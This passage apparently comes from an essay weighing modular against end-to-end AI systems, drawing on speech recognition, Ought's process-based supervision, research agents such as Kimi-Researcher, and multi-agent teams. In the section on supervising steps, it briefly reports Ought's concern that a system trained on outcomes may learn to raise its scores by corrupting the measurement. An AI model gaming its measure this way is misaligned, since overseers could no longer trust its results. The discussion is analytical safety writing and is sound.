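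Hanson's comparison explains the speech case fairly well. A recogniser has to weigh sounds against word probabilities at every moment, so those two jobs need close coordination, while a recogniser and a flight-booking program need very little. The comparison is a weaker guide to the drawbacks of integration. Large firms suffer from slow management and poor incentives, which a large network need not have, so any drawbacks of merging networks would have to come from elsewhere. One source may be the competing goals of different speech tasks. Ma, Yu and Chen (2025) argue in *X-Talk* that single models for spoken dialogue often struggle to balance these goals, and that a carefully designed cascade can match or outperform such models.

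### Supervising steps instead of results

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in 2022 by the research organisation Ought, makes a related case for systems that people can follow. It describes a spectrum from *process-based* systems, in which people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each one, to *outcome-based* systems, which developers optimise end-to-end for the final result. Ought places Drexler's services in between, because each service has a clear role but learns from its own results.

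If someone asked whether iron supplements would help them, a process-based system would clarify the question, search for studies, discard any that are irrelevant or badly designed, and summarise the others. A supervisor could judge every step without waiting to find out whether the supplements worked. This matters most for tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, where results come too late to train on. Ought also favours process-based systems for safety, because a capable system trained for results may learn to produce good scores by corrupting the measurement.

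Parts of a system that are trained together may not do what their names suggest. MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, has one network that represents the position, another that predicts how a move changes it, and a third that evaluates it and suggests moves. Because DeepMind trained all three together to win, the second network need not contain a model of the game that anyone could understand. Engineers could likewise keep a layer called "phonemes" in a jointly trained speech recogniser and find that its outputs no longer corresponded to phonemes.

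Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training it end-to-end, and that structured systems for vision and language had fallen far behind end-to-end ones on standard tests. It hopes that process-based systems could preserve their structure by using one component to review every proposed change and reject those that blurred another component's role, even if they improved the results.

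Ivan Vendrov replied that the people who maintain such a system would have little reason to include this rule, since they would be under strong pressure to optimise for the result. He thinks separate parts have a better chance if they are cheaper. A robot arm could use one network trained end-to-end, or a general vision network joined to a general action network through a shared description of objects. A company with 10 kinds of camera and 10 kinds of arm would need 100 end-to-end networks to cover every combination, but only 20 separate parts. Papi and colleagues saved effort in the same way by assembling 12 translation cascades from seven ready-made models.

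Vendrov limits this argument to cases where training costs more than running the finished system. Developers can also spread training costs across many tasks by adapting one large model instead of building separate parts, but he wasn't sure whether such models would be as safe as process-based ones.

Supervising steps doesn't require separate parts either. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on each step of a model's written reasoning led to significantly better performance than feedback on final answers, even when performance was measured by final answers. This agrees with the theory of intermediate labels, but someone still has to define and judge the steps. The 2025 survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* criticises one way of training research agents on preferences between alternative steps, because developers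 have to divide tasks into steps by hand and the method becomes brittle when a new task needs a different division.

*Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that research on Ought's idea continues, partly under the name MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). "Myopic" means that training rewards each step without regard to its later results, but the supervisor who approves the step does think ahead.

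### Do the conditions for the change hold elsewhere?

Developers of research agents, which search the web and write up what they find, have moved towards end-to-end training. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* describes an agent trained this way on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin of OpenAI contrast this with the usual approach, in which engineers lay out a graph of operations and use language models for some of them. They argue that the trained agent learns flexible strategies that would break if scripted by hand.

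Whether other fields will follow depends on how much they resemble speech recognition and translation, which suited end-to-end training in four ways.

| Condition | Speech and translation | Research questions with a known answer | Management and long-range forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many input-output pairs | Yes | Developers have to create them | No |
| Short tasks | Seconds of speech, or a sentence | Dozens of steps or more | Months to decades |
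| Cheap measure of success | Yes | Yes | No |
| Differentiable path from input to output | Yes | No, but there is a substitute | No, and the substitute lacks results to learn from |

Nobody has millions of research projects paired with correct results to train on, so the Chinese company Moonshot AI built a program to generate and check training questions for its research agent (*Kimi-Researcher*, 2025). *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) also relies on artificial training questions. End-to-end training raised Kimi-Researcher's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, from 8.6% to 26.9%. Moonshot AI left workflows that combine several leading models out of its comparison, so the result shows that the training helped, but not that it beats a good modular system.

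A shortage of data may also be temporary. Sennrich and Zhang enabled translation networks to overtake phrase-based systems with at least 150 times less text than before, mostly by using better settings. The shortage is harder to overcome in management, because companies make few major decisions of any one kind and the circumstances rarely repeat.

Tasks vary in how long it takes to get feedback on a result. Google's first phone recogniser had a correct transcript for every 2.8 seconds of speech it was trained on. Kimi-Researcher takes an average of 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task, and its training rewards depend on the final answer. An adviser on vaccine policy might have to wait decades to learn whether a forecast was right.

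A program can check an exam answer almost as easily as it can count word errors, but it can't easily tell whether a reorganisation was wise. Modular systems may still disappear from management, because companies may optimise for a poor measure anyway. Ngo expects companies to remove human managers who no longer improve on an AI's advice, and then perhaps to give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Google could drop BLEU training from its translator because human ratings had shown that it didn't help, but companies have no such quick check on decisions whose effects take years to appear.

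**A differentiable path.** In a recogniser, training can calculate how a small change to each parameter would change the error. It can't do this through a web search, because a search engine doesn't return that information. Reinforcement learning offers a substitute. The agent makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The credit this assigns is crude. In Kimi-Researcher's training, if a correct attempt has T steps and earns a reward r, step i receives

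r · γ^(T − i), with γ between 0 and 1

With γ = 0.95, a made-up value, the first step of a 10-step success gets 63% of the reward and the first step of a 40-step success gets 14%. This discounting encourages short searches, but a step's share of the reward depends on its position, not on whether it helped.

Credit is even harder to assign when several agents work together. Moonshot AI's later model Kimi K2.5 can act as an *orchestrator*, which divides a task among sub-agents and combines their results. Schmid's *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* explains that Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator but kept the sub-agents frozen, because a correct final answer doesn't show which of them deserves the credit. So even Moonshot AI, which favours end-to-end training, did not train all the agents jointly.

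The comparison with speech is therefore strongest for research questions that a program can check, and there it supports Shah. For management and long-range forecasting, it gives neither side much support. The lack of good results to train on makes it hard to train a system end to end, and also hard to show that a modular system works.

### Narrow parts and general models that exchange text

The parts that disappeared from recognisers and phrase-based translators were narrow, and few of them worked outside their own system. Many modular systems now consist of general language models that exchange messages in ordinary language. A general model can interpret a message that no engineer planned for and can request missing information.

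Most of this history is about systems built from narrow parts with hand-made interfaces, so it is much stronger evidence against such systems than against teams of general models. In the closest comparison for general models, which comes from speech translation, the best cascades built around LLMs scored within two points of the best direct systems on four tests.

Writers who apply the history to current systems don't always make this distinction. The engineer Lance Martin (2025) argues that the structure people impose on models often limits how much they gain from growing computing power, and gives hand-designed image features as an example. Rogers (2026) separates a hard reading of Sutton's essay, that scale is all a developer needs, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. The speech results support the soft reading,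 which leaves open whether two large general models should merge into one.

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, a 2026 announcement from an AI company, cites Sutton to argue against voice systems that use a separate component to detect when someone has finished speaking. The company's own model takes in and produces sound in 200-millisecond slices and controls when it talks without that specialized component. But the system still divides work between two general models. When a question needs longer reasoning, the first model passes it to a second that works in the background. On a test of spoken reasoning questions, the first model got 75.7% right alone and 96.5% with the second model's help. The interface between them is unusually wide because the first model sends the whole conversation instead of a single question.

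Kimi K2.5 does without a human-designed division of labour, as Ngo predicted, but still uses instructions that people can read, which Ngo also expected to be uncompetitive. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the model creates and directs its sub-agents without predefined roles or workflow, and finishes up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports teams of up to 100 sub-agents for K2.5 and 300 for its successor, K2.6. Freezing the sub-agents probably helps keep the instructions readable, because the orchestrator has to write in a way they already understand. If developers later train both sides together, the messages could lose their ordinary meaning, as Ought warned about jointly trained components.

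Exchanging text can still make a system perform worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. Teams with a central coordinator did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones. A single agent keeps a full record of its work, whereas team members have to compress their information into messages, much as a speech recogniser compresses a recording into a transcript.

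Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of a task alone. This fits Shah's view that structured systems lose their advantage as models improve, although the threshold is approximate, because the statistical model behind it explains 37% of the variation in results. The fixed budget left each team member with less computing power than the single agent had. Nobody trained the teams to work together, so the experiment measures the performance lost by dividing the work but does not test what joint training would add.

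Kim and colleagues measured 17.2-fold error amplification in teams of agents that worked independently, compared with 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator that checked the work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise finds that structure helps control coordination overhead as teams grow. If every agent talks to every other, 10 agents have 45 possible conversations and 20 have 190. If one agent coordinates and the others talk only to it, the numbers are 9 and 19. This gives some support to Hanson's claim that larger systems need more internal structure. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) goes further and recommends that when a model isn't good enough for a task, developers should often look for a smaller task before a better model.

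### Inspection, bounded roles and replaceable parts

Accuracy is only part of the dispute. People who favour modular AI for safety also want its interfaces to let them inspect what passes between the parts, limit what each part can do, and replace a faulty part without rebuilding the rest. Merging recognisers and translators affected these three abilities differently.

End-to-end models mostly eliminated replaceable parts. Engineers partly restored them by learning to subtract a recogniser's internal language model and add a new one. Cascades kept their replaceable parts throughout, and *SpeechT* (2025) lists the ease of adding a specialised legal or medical translator among their advantages.

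Replacing separate parts with a single network removed only some of the limits on what a system could do. The network no longer had to account for every source word or keep to the words in a lexicon, but it was still limited to its overall task, such as translation.

In a team of general models, the limits lie mainly outside the models. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes research agents that have no fixed roles. The surrounding program changes an agent's instructions and tools with each assignment, so the same agent may browse the web and then review another agent's work. The program also caps the number of agents and how long they work, and it unlocks the tool for sending the final report only late in the process. Such limits can restrict what an agent does, but they don't remove its other abilities, which a lexicon never had. This brings back the first half of Ngo's dilemma, because each part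 is now powerful enough to need its own safety case.

Inspection became hardest inside the merged networks. Anyone can read a cascade's transcript, but Billa needed probes to look for text inside speech LLMs and recovered only part of it. The old systems, with millions of phrase-table entries, weren't always easy to understand either. Vendrov doubts that complex modular systems are generally easier to reason about. He thinks he could often predict a system's failures better from knowing what its developers optimised it for than from reading thousands of lines of code.

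Self-driving cars show that the need to inspect a system can keep developers using separate parts with interfaces between them. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most deployed self-driving cars still use modular systems, because researchers have not settled how to explain end-to-end systems or assure their safety. Speech recognition companies had less reason to wait for answers to such questions before switching to end-to-end models, because a wrong word in a dictated message rarely hurts anyone.

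*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a compromise in which some developers of driving systems keep separate modules, for jobs such as predicting how other vehicles will move, but train them jointly. Engineers can then look at the predictions as well as the final steering decision. This helps with safety only if the module's outputs remain predictions of how other vehicles will move throughout training, so developers need to keep checking them against what those vehicles did.
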